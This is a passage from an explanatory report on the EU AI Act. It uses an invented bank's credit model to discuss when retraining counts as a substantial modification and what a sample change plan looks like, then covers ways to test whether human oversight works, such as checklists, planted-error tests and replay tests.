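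It is also unclear whether a change that only improves the system "affects" compliance. CERRE points to the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, under which a modification counts as substantial if it changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk. On that approach, retraining that only improved accuracy would not be substantial. But the AI Act's definition does not mention increased risk, so a strict authority could disagree.

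In either case, the provider has to test the new model to find out whether the retraining affects compliance. A provider that treats retraining as routine may therefore avoid formalities, but it should still run the tests.

Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The official consolidated text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*, sets no deadline for them, although it sets one for guidelines on combining the Act with product laws. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* reported that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and they do not appear to have come out by early December.

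The closest official example comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, which defines substantial modification in much the same way as the AI Act. According to CERRE, the Commission's draft guidance on that law treats a software update as substantial, rather than routine, if it brings new or greater risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for companies. The bank could use the same method, but not the same thresholds, because they concern cyberattacks rather than unfair refusals.

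### Whether a plan exempts periodic retraining

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications as long as the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE gives the example of a system that learns online from its users' feedback, and adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

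The bank's yearly retraining fits this rule poorly. Recital 128 of the Act describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The bank's model does not adapt between one March and the next, and people decide whether to replace it. A fully automated pipeline would fit that description better, so removing the person would, oddly, make the rule more likely to apply.

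But the bank probably doesn't need the special rule, because the general definition already excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned. Article 13 supports this reading. It requires the instructions for use of every high-risk system, not just those that continue to learn, to list any changes that the provider determined in advance.

Periodic retraining is arguably exempt if the provider planned it, whether or not the system "continues to learn". One could object that this would make the special rule for systems that continue to learn redundant, and that lawmakers must have meant to exempt only those systems. A better explanation is that nobody can plan exactly how such a system will change, so the special rule confirms that it is enough for the provider to set limits on the change.

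It is harder to say how detailed the plan must be. A provider that wrote only "the model will be retrained from time to time" would have foreseen the retraining but not its effects. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe any predetermined changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. A cautious provider would therefore specify the data, the tests and the acceptable results. If any of the new model's results fell outside the plan's limits, the bank could no longer argue that it had planned that change.

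A bank that left retraining out of its first assessment can probably correct the omission. CERRE explains that a substantially modified system counts as a new system. The bank could therefore add a plan for later retrainings when the new system is assessed.

### What a new conformity assessment involves

A conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include credit scoring, hiring and education, the provider does this without involving an outside body (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*).

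The rules are stricter for biometric systems (Annex III, point 1). Their providers can choose internal assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments. Most of the standards are still missing, so a provider would probably need a notified body. AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure in the law covering that product.

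In an internal assessment, the provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that the development process and monitoring match that documentation. According to a compliance guide by Standard Intelligence, each part of the quality system should also be documented and in operation. The provider then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, makes sure the entry in the EU's database is correct.

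According to CERRE, the Blue Guide allows a provider to reuse tests and documents on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. If the bank only fitted its model to newer loans, it would have to repeat the tests of accuracy, calibration and bias, but could keep most of its evidence on logging and on the controls that let officers override a score.

Suppose this takes 300 hours of staff time, or €15,000, and delays the release by two months. The cost of retraining rises from €60,000 to €75,000, and the payback period from 3.6 months to 4.5. The delay costs more than the staff time, because the old model's extra wrong decisions cost €16,700 a month, or €33,400 over the two months. For this bank, the main benefit of planning a retraining in advance is therefore a faster release.

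### When a deployer retrains a supplier's model

If the bank had bought its system from a vendor, and retraining it on the bank's own loans counted as a substantial modification, Article 25 would make the bank the provider. A deployer also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

Whether a bank that retrains a vendor's model becomes its provider depends on what the vendor planned. If the vendor's conformity assessment covered retraining by customers, with a particular tool and within stated limits, a bank that stays within those limits remains a deployer. If the vendor did not plan for retraining and the retraining affects compliance, the bank becomes the provider and needs its own technical documentation, quality management system, conformity assessment and post-market monitoring.

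CERRE calls the scope of the vendor's initial assessment a strategic choice because it determines how the burden of reassessment is divided along the supply chain. A vendor that plans for a wide range of changes has more to test at the start and keeps the provider's duties. If the plan is narrow, the work passes to any customer whose retraining goes beyond it. A buyer should read the list of predetermined changes in the instructions for use before signing the contract.

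Once the bank becomes the provider, the vendor is no longer the provider of that system but must still help the bank. Under the July 2026 amendment, it must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the bank targeted technical access for testing and validation (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*). The vendor can still protect its trade secrets, which may lead to disputes over training data and model design. CERRE notes that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The bank would have to tell the vendor, however, to get this help.

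A deployer can also substantially modify a system without retraining it. In another of CERRE's variants, the retailer uses the vendor's settings menu to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for its shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may have changed. The same could be true if the bank moved its refusal threshold from 10% to 6.6% as a cheaper alternative to retraining. A deployer should check whether the vendor planned for the new setting before assuming it is free to use it.

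### A planned update that disrupts other systems

Retraining a model can cause harm elsewhere even when the provider plans it well and stays within every limit. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Its score feeds into a second system, which suggests anaesthetic doses, and a third, which monitors ward patients for signs of deterioration. The third system sounds the alarm sooner for high-risk patients than for low-risk ones, to spare staff needless alarms. A fourth uses its results to help allocate beds.

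The vendor of the risk score then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A change plan declared in advance covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia and ward systems now receive scores that may lie outside the range their vendors used for validation, so the ward system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

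Suppose the old score put 200 of 1,000 patients in the high-risk class and the new one puts 140 in it. The other 60 move to the low-risk class, where the ward system waits longer before it sounds an alarm. Suppose also that 16 of the 800 patients in the old low-risk class deteriorated, or 2%. If four of the 60 added patients deteriorate too, the figure becomes 20 of 860, or 2.3%. The risk score has become more accurate, but the ward system now applies its longer wait to a group in which a larger share of patients deteriorate.

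CERRE leaves open who is responsible for such effects. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how a system interacts with other AI systems. This analysis helps only if the ward system's vendor knows about the update. Only the hospital sees all four systems, so it should ask each vendor for notice of updates and test the ward system on the new scores before accepting them.

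The bank may also have come to depend on the old scores. Another program might use the default probability to set interest rates, and loan officers may have learned to look harder at any score above 10%. If a recalibrated model gives 10% to applicants who used to score 6.6%, those officers will have many more files to read closely. Before the new scores appear, the bank should warn them and allow them more time for reviews.

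### Change plans in American medical device law

US law has more developed rules for planned changes. Since December 2022, medical device manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for authorisation. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new submission for each one. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

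Under that guidance, a plan has three parts. The first describes the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make and states whether a program or a person will carry them out. The second, a modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update, with acceptance criteria for each modification. In the third, an impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together. If a retrained model fails the criteria, the manufacturer may not release it under the plan.

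The main difference from the AI Act is who reviews the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device reaches patients. Under the AI Act, the bank would write its own plan and approve it in the conformity assessment, and an authority might look at it only after something had gone wrong. For medical devices in the EU, a notified body would usually review the plan. The FDA's guidance is also much more specific about what the plan should contain than the AI Act's words "foreseen or planned", which makes it a useful model for companies outside medicine.

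### A sample plan for the bank

The plan below combines the American structure with the AI Act's requirements. All its figures are assumptions.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the risk of default within 12 months on consumer loans, and nothing else |
| Timing | Every March, or after an alarm that the modelling team has traced to a change in risk |
| Permitted data | The bank's own loans from the last four years whose 12-month outcomes are known, with the same input fields as before |
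| Permitted changes | The model's fitted weights and its calibration, but not its inputs, design or type of output |
| Overall limits | On 6,000 recent loans held back from training, defaults within 15% of the predicted number, and an AUROC no more than 0.01 below the old model's |
| Subgroup limits | For employees, self-employed people, men, women and each age band, defaults within 25% of the predicted number |
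| Limits on refusals | In no group does the approval rate fall by more than two percentage points compared with the current model, or four compared with the model first assessed |
| Trial run | For three months, the new model scores every application beside the old one, without affecting any decision |
| Connected systems | The people in charge of pricing and collections test their programs on the new scores |
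| Rollback | The old model stays ready for a year, and the head of modelling can restore it the same day |
| Signatures | The head of modelling signs the test results, and a risk manager from outside the team signs the release |
| Outside the plan | If the model misses a limit or needs new inputs, the bank stops and assesses whether the change is a substantial modification |

The subgroup limits are wider because the groups are smaller. If 600 of the 6,000 loans went to self-employed people and the model correctly predicts a 10% default rate, or 60 defaults, the actual number could still be anywhere from about 46 to 74 by chance. A limit of 15% would therefore often reject a good model. The drawback of a wider limit is that a model that underestimates this group's risk by a fifth may pass.

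Comparing a retrained model's approval rates with those of the first model, as well as the current one, prevents small declines from adding up unnoticed. If each yearly retraining could lower the approval rate for self-employed people by two percentage points, the rate could fall by ten points in five years without anyone departing from the plan. CERRE suggests a similar legal safeguard, a periodic reassessment of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It warns that this would also add to companies' compliance work.

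The trial run shows who would gain or lose from the new model. Suppose it covers 10,000 applications and the two models make different recommendations on 400. Reading those 400 files takes 67 hours and costs about €3,300. Many will be borderline cases in which the file doesn't clearly support either recommendation. Suppose the file does settle the matter in 150 cases, and the new model is right in 100 of them and the old one in 50. The new model then makes 50 fewer such errors per 10,000 applications, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Reviewers can skip the other 9,600 files because the models agree on them, but the trial then can't reveal errors that both models make.

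Running the new model without letting it change any applicant's answer also lowers the bank's legal risk. The controller that Sadeghian and colleagues tested sends one case in five to the new model. With real applicants, an authority might treat that as releasing a modified system or as testing in real-world conditions. The Act's exemption for research and development doesn't cover real-world testing, and CERRE lists a testing plan, registration and informed consent among the conditions for such testing.

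The trial produces no repayment outcomes for a year, so the bank has to judge the new model's risk estimates on past loans. If interest rates have risen since those loans were signed, the estimates could pass every test and still be wrong for today's applicants.

### Who or what releases the new version

The bank could let a program release every new model, require a person's approval each time, or allow automatic release only within set limits. The Act seems to permit all three for planned changes. The signed declaration rules out fully automatic release for a substantial modification.

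**Fully automatic release** is fast because no meeting is needed to approve the new model, and each day with the declining model costs the bank about €560 in extra wrong decisions. It suits systems where outcomes are known quickly and mistakes cost little, but not the bank's, where a bad model could refuse people for months before any outcome revealed the problem. It also leaves the bank more exposed to manipulated repayment records. Article 15 requires providers to take measures against such manipulation where appropriate.

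The risk of approving a bad model also grows if the program keeps training new models until one passes the tests. If each bad model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. The bank should limit the number of attempts or use fresh test data for each.

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a textbook on secure AI systems, urges extra care with fully automated retraining and release when a system processes personal data. It recommends version control and documentation so that staff can trace changes and return to an earlier model. Although these precautions don't prevent a bad release, they help the bank recover from one.

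A person who reviews a retrained model before approving it can catch problems that nobody thought to measure. A risk manager, for example, might notice that the training data include a month when the bank's payslip reader was broken. But someone who receives a report full of passed tests may sign it without looking further, for the same reasons that loan officers accept wrong scores.

Suppose 10 of every 100 new models would make the bank's decisions worse, and the automatic tests stop eight of them and pass all the good ones. The approver then sees 92 models, two of which are bad. An approver who catches half of the bad ones prevents one bad release. If a bad model would have caused 200 extra wrong decisions before the bank noticed, at €500 each, that saves €100,000. At 20 hours per model, the 92 reviews cost €92,000, only slightly less than they save. If the tests stop only five of the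 bad models, the approver sees 95 models and prevents 2.5 bad releases on average, which saves €250,000 and costs €95,000.

Approval is therefore most useful where automatic tests are weak, as they are at the bank because its labels arrive so late. But an approver can also reject good models. If each wrong rejection keeps the declining model in use for another three months and costs the bank €50,000, rejecting three of the 90 good models would cancel almost all of the gain.

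Under **automatic release within limits**, a program releases any new model that meets every limit in the plan, and a person decides on the others. This saves people's time for unusual cases. It also fits the Act's idea of a planned change well, because the provider has already assessed models that stay within the limits. For a system that retrains every working day, it may be the only practical form of control. Having people approve 250 models a year at 20 hours each would take 5,000 hours, the work of about three people.

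The limits cover only what someone chose to measure, and they can become outdated as conditions change. If the plan has no limit for applicants who recently moved to the country, a program could release a model that refuses most of them. People therefore have to review the limits regularly, and look at some of the models that passed as well as those that failed.

The bank retrains about once a year, so human approval costs it roughly €1,000 and delays the new model by perhaps a week. Both are small compared with the damage a bad model could do, so the sample plan requires a signature. The bank has a better case for automating the return to the old model when the new one has an obvious fault, such as giving thousands of applicants the same score. It has already assessed and used the old model, so it knows how that model behaves, and it can investigate the fault afterwards. But if it replaced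 the old model because of serious drift, it might do better to have officers decide without a score until someone has found the cause of the fault.

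## Testing whether an oversight arrangement works

Suppose an authority inspects the invented bank in 2028 and finds trained loan officers, a working override button and a signature on every model release. The bank has human oversight, but its officers may still approve most of the system's wrong recommendations. Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, and to judge that, the authority needs to know what officers do when the system is wrong.

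### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places the possible methods between two extremes. One is a checklist based on Article 14, which an auditor uses to check, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training and has a stop button. The other is an empirical test, in which researchers have overseers supervise the system for a set time and record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

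A checklist requires few resources and can prove that oversight fails, for example when an officer has no override button, but it can't prove that oversight works. Two banks could tick the same boxes while officers caught 70% of wrong outputs at one and 20% at the other. Adding items doesn't solve this, and Langer and colleagues point out that the list has no natural end. It could also cover each overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

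An empirical test measures what overseers actually do, but it takes far more staff time and needs people who know how to study human behaviour. Its results may not apply to other settings. Supervising an autonomous vehicle may require hours of sustained vigilance, while overseeing credit scores may require training in ethical reasoning. Even within the bank, a result applies only to the model version, officers and workload tested. Langer and colleagues leave open whether to repeat a test after each system update or change of staff. The bank retrains its system about once a year, which changes the errors the system makes, so a test soon after each release would be sensible.

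Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. This saves money, but it misses arrangements that pass every item and still catch few errors. It would be better to use the checklist to reject arrangements that can't work and then test those that pass.

According to the same paper, vague requirements may lead small companies to avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply, while letting others defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. A provider that writes down its pass mark before the test gives up that defence.

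### Four conditions for effective oversight

A test can show that overseers miss errors without showing why. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions, so checking each condition may reveal the reason. The table applies the conditions to a loan officer and to the person who approves a retraining.

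| Condition | Loan officer | Approver of a retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: being able to change the outcome | An override changes the decision the applicant receives | Can refuse the new model before anyone uses it |
| Epistemic access: knowing enough about the risk and how to avert it | Has the payslips, the results for each group and time to read them | Knows the suspected cause, the results for each group and whose decisions would change |
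| Self-control: being able to choose an action and carry it out | Stays attentive after hundreds of correct scores | Still reads the report closely after years of passed tests |
| Fitting intentions: wanting to reduce the risk | Does not lose a bonus by refusing a loan | Did not build the model and has no release target to meet |

Sterz and colleagues exclude performance monitoring and engineering decisions from human oversight, but they consider their definition broad enough to cover many other roles around an AI system.

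Causal power is the easiest condition to check. An auditor could override ten test scores and follow each one to the decision letter. This would expose what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work.

Knowledge is harder to check because the overseer needs to know enough, but not everything. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14(4) mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. This gap matters at the bank, where a misread income is an input error. The approver lacks repayment outcomes, which are still a year away at release.

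A reliable system can erode its overseers' self-control. Sterz and colleagues describe "learned carelessness", in which people turn their attention elsewhere and stop checking after nothing bad has happened for a while.

The Act says little about the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the same person uses the system's output to decide and also oversees it, as the loan officers do. Accountability may make people more attentive, but someone who has to file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand. The bank's officers must record a reason whenever they override, so accepting the system's output is less work. The bank could correct this by also asking for a written reason for a random share of the outputs they accept.

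In this account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. An officer who has five minutes per file, too little to compare the payslips with the system's figures, would not be morally responsible for missing a misread income. The law may still hold the officer responsible. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough, so their conditions help to explain a poor test result but do not set a threshold for passing.

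### What the draft European standard covers

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which may eventually specify how to test it. Human oversight now has its own part in the 18229 series, though in December 2025 the Spanish agency AESIA still listed it under Part 1, with logging and transparency. The draft is mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI.

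*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, names three categories of oversight measure in its contents list: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The contents list is free, but the full text costs at least €105.20 in Germany. Judging by the names alone, the bank's quarterly re-examination of files would belong to the first category, an on-screen warning about an unusual income to the second, and a supervisor watching a dashboard to the third. It is less obvious where a loan officer who decides every application belongs.

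Another heading concerns the reaction timeframe. A person has to notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out before the harm occurs. The loan officer has until the bank pays out the money, whereas someone overseeing a factory robot may have milliseconds. The draft has a separate clause for cases where it is technically infeasible for a person to intervene in real time. A provider might then build limits into the machine, but the draft's requirements aren't clear from the heading.

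The draft also has clauses on helping overseers interpret outputs, on training material and on overload. The heading "Testing for automation bias" suggests that the draft goes beyond the awareness of that bias mentioned in Article 14(4)(b). But the clause takes up less than a page, so it probably doesn't set out a detailed procedure. The contents list doesn't show whether the clause includes a minimum catch rate. None of the headings mentions drift or retraining.

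DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The outcome does not appear to be public as of early December. If the national standards bodies voted in favour, CEN and CENELEC might be able to skip the usual separate formal vote. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of their announcement, they allowed this in October 2025 for AI standards due in the last quarter of 2026. In late November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

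After CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission reviews it and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. A system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the Act only after that citation. The Commission cited the quality management standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Until it also cites the oversight standard, a bank that follows the draft may learn from it but gains no legal advantage.

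The presumption would help the bank in a dispute, because an authority would have to show what was wrong with its oversight. But Sterz and colleagues expect courts to examine whether the oversight in a given case is effective, and warn that the standards may not withstand legal scrutiny. A provider that had followed the standard but measured a catch rate of 20% could still be in legal difficulty.

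### A test with planted errors

The most direct test is to plant wrong outputs among right ones and count how many the overseers correct. AESIA recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode for this, which deployers can use before release and in training. In its example, a system proposes an unsuitable dose for an insulin pump, and the doctor has to spot the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The bank should record separately whether an officer noticed a planted error and whether they corrected it.

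The number of planted errors depends on how precise the result has to be. If the bank expects a catch rate *c* of about 70% and wants to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs:

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ 0.10² = 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 81

If the officers catch 57 of the 81 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%. Out of 2,000 wrong recommendations a year, they would then miss between 400 and 800. The bank would need to plant 323 errors to halve the margin of error to five percentage points.

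The test also has to include right outputs, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every error. The more of them it includes, the closer it comes to daily work, where errors are rare and therefore easier to miss. But each file takes an officer 20 minutes:

| Share of files with a planted error | Files in the test | Hours | Cost at €50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 324 | 108 | €5,400 |
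| 10% | 810 | 270 | €13,500 |
| 5%, as in daily work | 1,620 | 540 | €27,000 |

The realistic version of the test costs more than three times the €7,764 a year that the Commission's 2021 study estimated for all human oversight of one system, but the cheapest version probably overstates how well the officers perform.

If all 20 officers take part, each sees about four planted errors. An officer whose true catch rate is 70% would miss at least two of four about 35% of the time, so the bank shouldn't use the results to appraise individuals. If only five officers share the 81 errors, the margin of error for the bank's overall catch rate grows from 10 percentage points to about 16, assuming officers' true catch rates typically differ from the average by about 14 points.

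The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as those the bank's reviewers have found in past files. If they are cruder, the catch rate will be higher than it would be for real errors. Some errors, such as unfair scores, are hard to plant. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions, which a system can't satisfy all at once. The bank would first have to choose one, for instance that two applicants who differ only in gender should get the same score.

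The bank can also use planted errors to choose between designs, such as two ways of displaying an explanation. It would need about 120 planted errors for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%. Few small providers could run tests this large often. Langer and colleagues suggest that oversight requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses, which pool many such studies.

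### Planting errors without harming applicants

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could lead to real mistakes. The bank could do this by giving officers closed files from earlier years, with names removed, in a copy of the system. At a catch rate of 70%, officers would miss about 24 of the 81 planted errors, but no applicant would be affected. The bank would still have to arrange cover for the officers' hours so that real applicants didn't wait longer.

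A more realistic method is to put invented applicants into the officers' normal queue. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. This is harder in lending, because an officer may want to phone the applicant. The bank would also have to block payments, letters and credit-bureau enquiries for the invented cases, and mark the cases in the logs so that reviewers didn't count them as errors by the system. The method doesn't strictly follow AESIA's advice, but it is consistent with the reason for it, since every real applicant keeps a genuine score.

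The bank should not falsify the scores of real applicants, even if a colleague checks each decision before it goes out. If that colleague overlooked 5% of the 24 errors that officers missed, about one person would receive a wrong decision because of the test.

### Why overseers behave differently when they expect a test

Officers who know they are being tested also know that some of the outputs are wrong. They will probably look harder and reject more, which raises both the catch rate and the false override rate. They may also concentrate better because someone is watching and no customers are calling. Learned carelessness takes months of correct scores to develop, so a one-afternoon test can't reproduce it. A planted-error test therefore shows what officers can do under good conditions, so a poor result is strong evidence that oversight doesn't work, but a good result is weaker evidence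 that it does.

Spreading the test over a year would make it more realistic. Each officer handles about 2,000 applications a year, of which about 100 have wrong recommendations. Adding four invented cases would barely change that number, and an officer who knew about them could not stay on guard all year. The bank can therefore tell staff that it runs such tests without saying when. If the announcement makes officers more careful throughout the year, that is an added benefit.

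The bank can also compare the result with how officers do on ordinary files. Its four quarterly samples contain 1,532 files, of which about 77 are expected to have wrong recommendations. Reviewers already look for these errors, so they need only note whether the officer corrected each one. If they found all 77, the bank could estimate its catch rate almost as precisely as from 81 planted errors.

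In practice, reviewers who find 70% of errors would provide about 54 cases, and the margin of error would be 12 points. The result would also be too favourable, because the errors reviewers miss are often ones that officers miss too. Planted errors avoid this bias because the bank knows where they all are. They also allow a test before launch, when there are no real cases yet. If officers caught 85% of the errors in an announced test but only 60% of those that reviewers found in daily work, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, and the bank should plan on 60% or less.

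### Replaying past data to test retraining decisions

Planted errors in single files can't show whether the bank responds well to drift. To test that, the bank can replay old records to the modelling team and to an automatic rule, and compare their decisions:

1. Someone outside the team builds 40 episodes from old loans with known outcomes. In 20 of them, this person raises the default rate for certain applicants, so that retraining would help. Ten contain a broken data feed, and ten contain only chance variation.
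2. The team and the rule receive the records in the order in which the bank would have received them, with repayment outcomes 12 months late.
3. For each simulated quarter, both decide whether to retrain. The team may also investigate, repair the data or wait.
4. The tester runs the old model and a retrained one on the later records and works out what each decision would have cost.

Suppose that every episode sets off an alarm and the rule always retrains. As before, a needless retraining costs €60,000, and a missed one loses the bank €140,000, which is the €200,000 it would have saved minus the cost of retraining. The results might be:

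| | Automatic rule | Modelling team |
|---|---|---|
| Needed retrainings carried out | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Needless retrainings | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 20 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| Avoidable cost | €1.2 million | €1.38 million |

The team is right more often, but its mistakes cost more in the test. That isn't enough reason for the bank to choose the rule, because half of the test episodes call for retraining, compared with 32% of the bank's real alarms in the earlier example. At 32%, the rule's mistakes would cost an average of €40,800 per alarm and the team's about €24,200. The team would have to miss 82% of the needed retrainings before the rule became cheaper. Anyone who runs such a test should therefore adjust the results to the bank's actual mix of causes.

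At 12 hours of staff time per episode, the team's part in the test would cost €24,000, less than half the price of one retraining. Team members may remember when interest rates rose, so the tester should remove the dates from the replayed records or recruit staff who joined later. The rule's designers should not have tuned it on the same records, because that would give the rule an unfair advantage. Team members who expect drift may also see it where there is none, so some episodes contain no drift, and the tester should not reveal how many.

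A replay also compresses months into hours and leaves out the wait for a meeting, so the tester should add the effect of the team's usual delay to the results. The replay can't include refused applicants, and its artificial drift covers only changes that someone thought of. The bank should add a few real episodes from its past, even though the right response to those is less certain.

The person who approves new models could take a similar test, using reports on old models, some with a known fault such as a month of misread payslips in the training data. The bank releases only about one model a year and might have a dozen suitable cases. If the approver caught half of 12 faulty models, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way. A dozen cases are therefore too few to measure the approver's catch rate, but they would still be useful for training the approver.
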